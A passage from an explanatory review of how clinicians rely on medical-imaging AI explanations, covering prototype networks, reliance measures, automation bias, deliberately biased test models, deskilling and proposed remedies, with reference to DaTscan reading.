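The network was a ProtoPNet, which scores an image by comparing patches of it with patches of training images. This one was adapted to choose among 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Each clinician went through three stages, at least a day apart, with 65 images in each. In the first they worked alone, in the second they saw the network's estimate, and in the third they saw the estimate and the prototypes behind it, shown as boxes and heat maps.

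| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the network's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Most of the reduction in error came from the estimate. Adding the prototypes lowered the average error by another 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly but significantly at both steps. Their stated trust may have fallen, but the change was not significant. On a five-point scale, their agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it.

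Ten clinicians are too few to rule out a useful effect. The researchers compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which hides small changes when people differ a lot. They also published each clinician's change. Analysing those changes gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of the prototypes, from a 4.5-day reduction in error to a 1.7-day increase.

The order of the stages is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the prototypes last, after two rounds of practice, so even a clear improvement in the third stage could have come from either the prototypes or the practice. The researchers suggest that some clinicians may have been more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. Showing the prototypes to half of the group in the second stage would have separated the effect of the prototypes from that of practice.

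The task was also unfamiliar to the sonographers, who normally measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart, and aren't trained to judge age by eye. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so most of them would have done better to copy it every time. In that situation, anything that persuades people to follow the network will lower their errors, even if it doesn't help them recognise its mistakes. Doctors who read DaTscans are trained to judge what the image shows, so they have less to gain from copying a network and should be better at noticing a poor match.

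### Why the matches confused people

With the prototypes, six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors and four made larger ones. One clinician's error fell by 7.1 days, and their agreement with the network rose from 49% of images to 98%. They wrote that seeing where the network was looking had "improved my level of trust and understanding". Another clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This clinician's agreement with the network fell from 97% of images before seeing any prototypes to 69%, and their average error grew by 4.4 days.

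One clinician complained that "the heat maps and boxes often bore no relationship to the test image". The box was sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the forehead, although the head in the new image was in a different position. The clinician thought some boxes covered areas with too much interference for anyone to analyse by eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". When Berti and colleagues questioned doctors about breast scans, one excused the poor matches in much the same way.

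Another clinician couldn't understand why some prototypes came from "gestations completely different from what was being looked at". This was probably due to the network's design. An ordinary ProtoPNet trains each prototype to represent one class, but Nicolson and colleagues removed that restriction because neighbouring ages share many features. A patch from a 20-week fetus could therefore count towards an estimate of 24 weeks. That is a reasonable way to compute an age, but the instructions had told the clinicians that the fetus was in a certain age range because "this looks like that", which implies that the prototypes come from the same range.

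The display also left out about a fifth of the network's reasoning. The researchers removed weak connections from the network so that four prototypes would account for an average of 80% of its reasoning, up from 42%. This let clinicians see most of the reasoning in a form short enough to read.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust suffered because the network's explanations did not match the clinicians' own reasoning. A melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, compared the features clinicians gave as reasons for their diagnoses with those in the AI's explanations. For 871 images where the clinician's diagnosis matched the AI's, trust rose with the overlap, but the correlation was only 0.087, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Shared reasons seem to make little difference when clinicians already agree with the diagnosis,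 though they may matter more when clinicians disagree.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, the format of the explanation made a larger difference. Radiologists most trusted the display closest to clinical reasoning, although it took the most effort to read. An abstract display often undermined their trust. A third display let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the system dropped, as it should, when the display exposed an error. However, they could not tell from this display whether the overall stage was right.

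Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which of the Oxford clinicians would benefit from the prototypes, but those who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose errors had shrunk (the correlation was −0.74). The researchers conclude that clinicians could tell when the explanations were helping. Alternatively, clinicians who liked the explanations may have followed the network more closely, which was usually a good idea. One clear exception was the clinician whose error grew most, by 4.6 days, who wrote that it was "interesting seeing visually" how the AI reached its estimate.

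### Measuring reliance

To measure how far the network moved each clinician, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) ÷ (first estimate − network's estimate)

The measure is 0 if the clinician ignores the network's estimate and 1 if she adopts it. It is negative if she moves her estimate away from the network's, and above 1 if she moves it past the network's. The researchers left out images for which her first estimate was within a week of the network's, since the two already agreed.

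The weight does not depend on the true age, so it can't show whether she was right to move. All ages in these two invented cases are in weeks.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True age | 30 | 30 |
| Clinician's first estimate | 26 | 31 |
| Network's estimate | 29 | 34 |
| Clinician's revised estimate | 28 | 33 |
| Weight of advice | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Clinician's error, before and after | 4, then 2 | 1, then 3 |

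In both cases the clinician moved her estimate two thirds of the way towards the network's. She was right to do so in case A, where the network's estimate was closer to the truth than hers, but in case B her original estimate was closer and the change made it less accurate.

The researchers' own measure, appropriate reliance, distinguishes the two cases. A clinician relies on the network if her revised estimate is closer to the network's than her first one was. This is appropriate if the network's error was smaller than her first error, and over-reliance if it wasn't. If the network's error was smaller and she kept her first estimate or moved away from the network's, she under-relied on it. If it wasn't smaller, keeping her first estimate was appropriate. Case A is therefore appropriate reliance and case B is over-reliance.

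This definition improves on earlier ones because it needs no cut-off for when an estimate counts as correct, but it can class good decisions as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks, the clinician first estimates 29, the network estimates 32, and she settles on 30. Her final answer is right, but it counts as over-reliance because she moved towards an estimate that was less accurate than her own. Averaging two estimates that err in opposite directions is often sensible, so if clinicians did this often in a study, the measure would overstate how much they over-relied on the network.

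The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 with the estimate alone to 0.71 with the prototypes, and appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. In the third stage, these clinicians ignored a better estimate (under-reliance) about twice as often as they followed a worse one (over-reliance).

### The same measure for a yes-or-no reading

On a DaTscan, the doctor and the network each choose between "normal" and "reduced". If her first reading agrees with the network's answer, she has no reason to change it. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and switching to the network's answer is appropriate only when the network is.

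Suppose a doctor reads 200 scans and disagrees with the network on 20 of them. The network is right in 14 of those cases and the doctor in the other 6. The table shows what she might do with the network's diagnosis alone and with two hypothetical explanations.

| | Switches when the network is right (of 14) | Switches when the network is wrong (of 6) | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 10 | 3 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
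| With explanation X | 13 | 5 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| With explanation Y | 11 | 1 | 16 of 20 (80%) |

With explanation X, she gets one more scan right than with the answer alone, but she does so by deferring to the network almost every time, and she now abandons five of her six correct readings. Deferring this often would do harm at a hospital where the network is less accurate. Explanation Y helps her tell the network's right answers from its wrong ones. If a study reported only the final column, or only overall accuracy, X would look like a small success, so researchers should report the switches for right and wrong answers separately.

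The measure also leaves out every scan that the doctor and the network both get wrong. If both call a faded putamen normal, they agree, so the case doesn't count as reliance. An explanation that made the doctor look again would be especially valuable in such cases, because the network's answer gives her no reason to. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to include such scans on purpose and count how often she corrects herself.

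Nicolson and colleagues suggest extending their measure by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, which would capture smaller changes. If a doctor first puts the chance of reduced uptake at 60%, sees the network's estimate of 90% and revises hers to 80%, her weight of advice is 0.67, the same as in cases A and B.

### Exemplars against highlighted regions

A larger experiment compared two kinds of explanation. In 2022, researchers in the United States used a website to show 220 physicians eight chest X-rays each, along with advice. They said the advice came from an AI that performed about as well as experts, but this AI did not exist, and they had taken the advice from an earlier study in which radiologists had chosen the cases. The researchers gave each physician six correct suggestions and two incorrect ones.

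The team also made the explanations, and each physician saw only one kind. Some saw boxes around the suspicious parts of the patient's X-ray. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. This second kind closely resembles the Athens display, in which every patient in a cluster gets the same exemplar.

| | Boxes | Exemplar |
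|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after correct advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses after incorrect advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on incorrect advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were more accurate than those shown exemplars. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. Physicians shown exemplars did 2.5 points better in these cases, but that difference is well within the range of chance, and the researchers warn that they had too few incorrect suggestions to detect a modest effect.

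Boxes helped most with a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with boxes and 46% with an exemplar. This makes sense because another patient's broken rib shows what a fracture looks like but not where to find this patient's. On a DaTscan the doctor already knows where to look, so a box around the putamen would tell her very little, while an exemplar would give her another scan to compare. The advantage of boxes might therefore shrink or disappear.

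The researchers also measured how quickly physicians adopted the advice, and they interpret fast adoption as reliance without checking. Boxes led physicians to adopt the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The physicians didn't seem to notice any of this, since the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

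Emergency and internal medicine physicians did better with boxes than with exemplars only when the AI's stated confidence was high, and radiologists did so only when it was low. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes easily persuaded the non-radiologists, while radiologists distrusted exemplars when the AI's confidence was low. The study used only eight X-rays, so the pattern may not hold for others. Three quarters of the participants were residents, so the results may not apply to senior readers.

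No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether adding an exemplar is better or worse than giving the advice alone. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared advice with and without box annotations in a study of 223 physicians. The annotations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not radiologists but made no clear difference to those of radiologists. However, all the advice in that study was correct, so trusting it could not lead physicians to a wrong diagnosis.

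### EEG patterns and their nearest prototypes

Prototypes seem to do much better in a study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype network that sorts intensive-care recordings into six categories, including seizures and several patterns that resemble them. One author, Cynthia Rudin, argues for replacing black boxes with models that people can follow.

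Eight medical professionals classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the network's help. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. With help, they saw each recording next to a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions. Five worked alone first and three had help first. Those three also did better with help, so practice alone can't explain the result, although it might in the Oxford study.

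With the network's help, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight participants improved. They recognised 45% of seizures without help and 65% with it. They also agreed with one another more often. All seven survey respondents felt they had become better at reading EEGs after the session with the network, compared with three after the session without it.

This is encouraging for a hospital with no EEG expert on duty at night. But the participants always saw the prototype and the bar chart of predictions together. People who are right less than half the time will improve by copying a network that is right more often, so the bar chart alone could have produced the whole gain. The main results also don't separate the recordings that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, which probably excluded many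 on which a network is most likely to fail. Only eight of the 13 people invited finished both sessions.

In the full system, each prototype comes with the number of experts who voted for each category, though the participants' simpler display left this out. A doctor can see that, for example, eight experts called a recording a seizure and ten called it something else. The network also has prototypes for recordings that fall between two categories. Vote counts would suit DaTscans well, because a system could show that two of three readers had called the matched scan normal. The doctor would then know that her patient's scan resembles one that experts found difficult, which she could not learn from the note "non-patient" on an Athens exemplar.

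### Examples when the AI is wrong

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used examples to explain an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. They chose the examples with Bayesian Teaching, a method that picks examples to convey the AI's reasoning, based on a model of how people learn. Medical experts who saw these explanations could predict what the AI would decide, and they were more likely to certify it for cases it got right than for cases it got wrong.

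This is the most favourable finding for examples, and it addresses the right question. But it needs a comparison with showing the AI's answer alone, because an expert who can see a collapsed lung on an X-ray will reject an AI's answer that the lung is normal, with or without examples. Being able to predict the AI's decisions is also useful, because a doctor who knows that a network tends to classify lopsided but faint scans as normal can be more careful with such scans, even when the explanation for a particular patient looks fine.

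A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts worked with prototypes and with visual attributes like those in Proto-Caps. They found the explanations helpful because these covered the features radiologists use, and they treated the model's answers as a second opinion. But they tended to rely on the model too much when its answers came with explanations. The researchers attribute this to the common fallacy that a model with good explanations must also be accurate.

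The two results may be compatible. Experts will probably reject an answer they can see is wrong, whatever examples accompany it. But when they can't see the error, as with borderline DaTscans and almost all MRI scans in early Parkinson's disease, familiar-looking features may be enough to persuade them.

*CheXplain* (2020), a design for chest X-rays developed with physicians, lets a physician select a region and see one set of images in which the AI made the same observation and another in which it made the opposite one. If the patient's image lacks the pattern that the matching images share, the diagnosis may be wrong. A DaTscan version would show the nearest normal scan and the nearest reduced scan side by side, with equal prominence. When the Athens network wrongly classified a patient as healthy, the doctor saw only a non-patient example. A patient's scan beside it might have looked like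 a better match and given the doctor a reason to doubt the answer.

### Trust and better decisions

Many studies only ask clinicians whether they trust the system. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, reviewed studies published up to March 2023. Of the 778 articles they screened, only ten measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no significant effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could lower it.

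The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies, and some were very weak. One had only two physicians, and another did not say clearly how many clinicians took part. The largest, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it, but this could be because people who like AI rate everything about it more highly.

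One of the ten studies deals directly with examples. Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 physicians and pharmacists four kinds of explanation for an AI's chemotherapy recommendations. The participants found examples and contrastive explanations easier to understand than the other two. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones, as with explanation X in the DaTscan table above.

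Earlier interviews by the same team suggest why. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they took too long, seemed redundant or didn't fit the case. Others read them only to confirm what they already thought. A doctor who has decided that a putamen is normal will probably find some likeness between it and a normal exemplar. To test her reading against the exemplar, she would have to look for differences first.

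*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a more recent review, also reports that many studies found more trust in systems that provide explanations. In one study, doctors felt comfortable with a psychiatric system partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them. But a system whose recommendations always match doctors' expectations will rarely change a decision, and an AI is most useful when its recommendation is correct and differs from the doctor's judgment.

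An AI tool can also make clinicians more accurate without earning more of their trust, so choosing tools by trust ratings alone can favor the less accurate option. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared several AI displays with the Centor score, a short checklist that doctors already use for sore throats. The AI support made clinicians more accurate, but they trusted it no more than the checklist. Their average trust rating was 4.82 when the AI explained itself with examples, compared with 4.95 for the checklist. Trust was lower, at 4.65, when the display included figures on the system's performance.

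## Overtrust when the system is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it. A doctor makes an omission error when she misses something because the system did not flag it, such as the hole that a small stroke has left in the striatum. She makes a commission error when she accepts a wrong answer, such as reporting a scan as reduced because the network classified it that way, although both commas are intact.

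According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Supporters hope that explanations will counter both tendencies, but an explanation could also make a wrong answer harder to reject.

### How an explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing

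When a network classifies a scan as normal and shows a normal exemplar with an expert's note, the exemplar adds no independent evidence, because the software chose it using the same latent vector that produced the classification. The doctor may still feel that an expert has confirmed the result. The network that Nazari and colleagues tested in Hamburg had a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 98.7%. If half of all referred scans are reduced, about 6.8% of its "normal" results are wrong. A doctor who treated the exemplar as a second, independent and equally accurate reader would estimate that risk at about 0.5%.

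Most explanations also show only the evidence for the diagnosis the network chose. A borderline scan may resemble several reduced scans almost as closely as it resembles the normal scan displayed as the explanation. For example, when the Athens system wrongly classified a patient as healthy, the doctor could not have seen how closely the patient's scan resembled the nearest Parkinson's exemplar.

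An explanation can also lead a clinician to stop examining the scan, because a plausible match or a highlighted putamen may make her feel that she has already checked the diagnosis. The temptation is probably strongest under time pressure, during a demanding task or when the system seems authoritative, the conditions that *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) associates with automation bias in general. There is little direct evidence for this effect. In the Oxford ultrasound study, Nicolson and colleagues found that clinicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on an image with prototypes and 17.2 seconds without them, so the prototypes did not speed them up.

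### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians spot a faulty model. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways). According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw the AI's answers with explanations and 231 saw the answers alone. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, explains that each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI's answers came from a biased model.

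In the university's own account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heat map on the chest X-ray. For the biased models, it highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as elderly patients' low bone density.

The table shows how accuracy changed from a baseline of about 73%. The figure for biased models with heat maps comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the others come from Malcom and Smith.

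| | Answer alone | Answer with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

On this evidence, the heat maps made little difference to how much the biased models misled clinicians. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by about nine points with the maps, slightly less than without them.

The result is discouraging because the maps did look different when the model was wrong. A map that highlights bone when the model is checking for pneumonia should raise suspicion. Jabbour's explanation is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Some participants may not have known which parts of an X-ray a good model would use. Others may have assumed that the model could see something they couldn't, as one doctor did in Berti and colleagues' breast study. An explanation that looks different for wrong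 answers can therefore still fail if its readers don't recognise the difference as a warning.

A relevance map centred on the skull would probably alarm a clinician reading a DaTscan. But she would need training to notice relevance values with an unexpected sign, which revealed some of the Hamburg network's errors.

Other studies suggest that explanations can do harm. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant selection in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. In imaging, the average effect of explanations seems to be small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when a relevance map was added. The 0.8-point gain from the map could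 be due to chance, and it could also combine a gain on scans the AI got right with a loss on those it got wrong.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how strongly a wrong suggestion affects radiologists, regardless of any explanation that comes with it. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

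| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a correct suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the system's suggestions were correct. Their accuracy differed more when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were then right less than half the time. The experiment included no readings without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may also have taught the radiologists to trust the system.

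In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to establish how much experience protects against this error, but the effect shrank with experience, as it did in mammography.

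Physicians can overtrust human advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whichever source they thought it came from. This is a reason to be careful with experts' notes on an exemplar, since a doctor who distrusts software may still defer to what she takes to be a colleague's opinion.

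### When the system is usually right

These experiments exaggerate how much accuracy a hospital would lose, because the researchers made the AI wrong far more often than a working system would be. The AI's suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, while the Hamburg network was wrong for about 4% of DaTscans. The experiments are more useful for showing how readers respond to each wrong answer, though this too may differ in practice, because a doctor who rarely sees an error may look for one less carefully.

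Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, wrong advice led experts to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Studies in other medical fields found similar rates, from 6% to 11%. Under time pressure, the experts did not make this error more often, but their wrong answers were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

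*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the strongest contrary result, from a randomised trial in lung pathology. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. In 477 of them, they corrected a mistake they had made without it, and in 32 they replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The AI was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologist switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of these.

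Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 of more than 5,000 cases, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. In 81 of the 120 cases where it was wrong, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI and ended up agreeing with its answer. Pathologists therefore had a correct diagnosis to abandon in at most 39 cases, and they abandoned it in 12 of them, or at least 31%.

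The same trial suggests that ignoring good advice did more damage than following bad advice. By subtraction, about 460 diagnoses were still wrong with the AI's help. Since the AI was wrong in only 120 cases, pathologists apparently kept or chose a wrong diagnosis at least 340 times when the AI had shown them the right one. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for rejecting an algorithm's information. The Oxford clinicians likewise ignored a better estimate more often than they followed a worse one. Rosbach and colleagues note that people generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice, when going halfway would often be more sensible.

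Radiologists have done well with AI support in routine screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it), so AI support does not seem to have led to more missed cancers. But the trial compared whole screening procedures, so it can't show what radiologists did when the AI was wrong.

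### Loss of skill after routine use

Doctors who rely on AI for months may also get worse at reading scans without it, and so at catching its errors. The evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks possible growths on live video. Sánchez reports a Polish study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This comparison can't separate lost skill from other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients.

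In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often each found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
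| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, without it, they did about as well as they had before, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced endoscopists' results hardly changed.

The study could have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. We can learn little from either study about DaTscans, which doctors read from still images without the time pressure of a live procedure. A department could watch for lost skill by having its doctors read a few scans each month without the network and comparing their accuracy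 from year to year.

### 43 errors in 1,000 referrals

Suppose 1,000 patients have a DaTscan, and half truly have reduced uptake. Given its sensitivity and specificity, the Hamburg network would miss 36 of the 500 reduced scans and call about 7 of the 500 normal scans reduced. The table shows how many of these 43 errors would remain if the reader caught half of them, and how many would remain if a convincing exemplar led her to catch only a quarter. Both catch rates are assumptions, and fractional error counts in the table are averages.

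| | Network's errors | Left if the reader catches half | Left if she catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed patients | 36 | 18 | 27 |
| False alarms | 7 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| Total | 43 | 21.5 | 32.25 |

The exemplar would leave about 11 more patients with a wrong result, nine of them missed and two with false alarms.

The assumed catch rates of a half and a quarter are at least realistic. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion, and moderately experienced ones 24.8%. The lung pathologists avoided the AI's wrong answer in only 27 of 120 cases. DaTscan readers might do much better, because all ten scans that the Hamburg network missed showed clearly reduced uptake in the putamen. But no experiment has shown that an exemplar lowers a reader's catch rate.

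The table also leaves out the 957 patients whom the network classified correctly. A doctor who distrusts the network will sometimes overrule it when it is right. If the exemplar kept her from doing so for just over 1% of these 957 patients, it would prevent about 11 errors and cancel out the harm.

A patient whose Parkinson's disease is missed may be told that he has essential tremor, or that a drug he takes is causing his symptoms. His doctor may then withhold the dopamine-replacing drugs that would have eased his slowness and stiffness, and order tests for conditions he doesn't have. The delay doesn't deprive him of a cure, since no treatment stops Parkinson's disease. His symptoms will probably get worse and bring him back to the doctor, but he could go without relief for months or years before then.

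A patient wrongly diagnosed with Parkinson's is told he has a progressive brain disease, and may change his plans for work and family. He may take drugs that have side effects and can't help him, while the real cause of his symptoms goes untreated. The mistake can be hard to discover, because a doctor may attribute the lack of progression to a mild form of the disease.

### Withholding answers that are probably wrong

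One remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, again with patients in acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw all the AI's answers. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong answers and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers decisions where the AI's answer was wrong or withheld, and the comparable decisions without AI.

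| | Without AI | Wrong answer shown | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's answer reversed the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left too many patients untreated. Some may have taken a withheld answer to mean that the patient did not have the disease. Before starting, everyone in that group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld answer could be either positive or negative, but this was evidently not enough to prevent undertreatment.

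A DaTscan network gives one answer instead of three, so a withheld answer may be less confusing. In an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task with a single answer, withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong advice. But the software in the clinicians' experiment had access to the correct diagnoses and withheld every wrong answer, which a real uncertainty flag can't be expected to do. If a hospital uses such a flag, the screen should display a message asking doctors to read the scan themselves whenever an answer is withheld, so that they don't mistake a missing answer for a normal result.

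### Other remedies and their evidence

Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own view before consulting the AI, and then check any disagreement. Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Reading first may therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. It also doesn't guarantee independent judgment. One radiologist in Wallert and colleagues' MRI study read every scan alone first and still missed six more patients with the software than without it. However, recording the first reading also lets a hospital measure how often its doctors abandon a correct reading after seeing the network's output.

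Showing the nearest example from the opposite class would directly counter one-sidedness, but this appears to be only a proposal so far. The closest evidence is mixed. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 118 people who were not medical experts compared relevance maps with counterfactual images, a form of contrastive explanation. They understood the counterfactual images better and were more satisfied with them, but they also trusted the AI more, which does not help when it is wrong. In Naiseh and colleagues' chemotherapy study, contrastive explanations did not help clinicians spot incorrect advice.

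The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. For a DaTscan network, overall accuracy is too crude for this. With the Hamburg figures and 1,000 referrals as above, about 1 in 15 "normal" answers would be wrong, but only about 1 in 70 "reduced" ones. A doctor who knew this could spend more time checking the "normal" results, but the figures would have to come from her own hospital. In the sore-throat study, clinicians trusted the AI less when they saw its performance figures, but that doesn't mean they caught more errors. Dratsch suggests displaying the probability of each answer, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. That would help only if the network's probabilities are reliable.

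Several researchers want software to require an explicit decision from the clinician. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe design sessions in which eight participants worked on ways to stop clinicians from skipping or misreading explanations. The resulting proposals included having clinicians confirm their decisions before the system acts on them, and showing suggestions that challenge their usual assumptions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* recommends documented confirmation before an AI's answer enters the medical record. Neither source reports testing whether such steps catch errors. Clinicians would probably be clicking a confirmation button out of habit within a week. If they had to enter the state of each putamen before seeing the system's answer, it would be harder to complete the step without looking at the scan.

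Some evidence supports training clinicians to avoid overtrust, though most of it is indirect. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice, so general knowledge of AI does not remove the problem. When the software in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment withheld its wrong answers, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before regained all of their lost accuracy, while the others regained only a quarter. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

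Training doctors on the network's failures is more specific, but no clinical test of it seems to exist. A hospital could start with a practice set that includes scans the network got wrong, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study practised only on correct suggestions. For the Hamburg network, the set would contain mostly patients with a faded putamen whom it classified as normal. Each doctor would give her own reading, see the network's answer and exemplar, decide whether to change her mind, and only then learn the correct reading. The hospital could then test on new scans whether these doctors catch more of the network's errors than colleagues who practised only on its correct answers.
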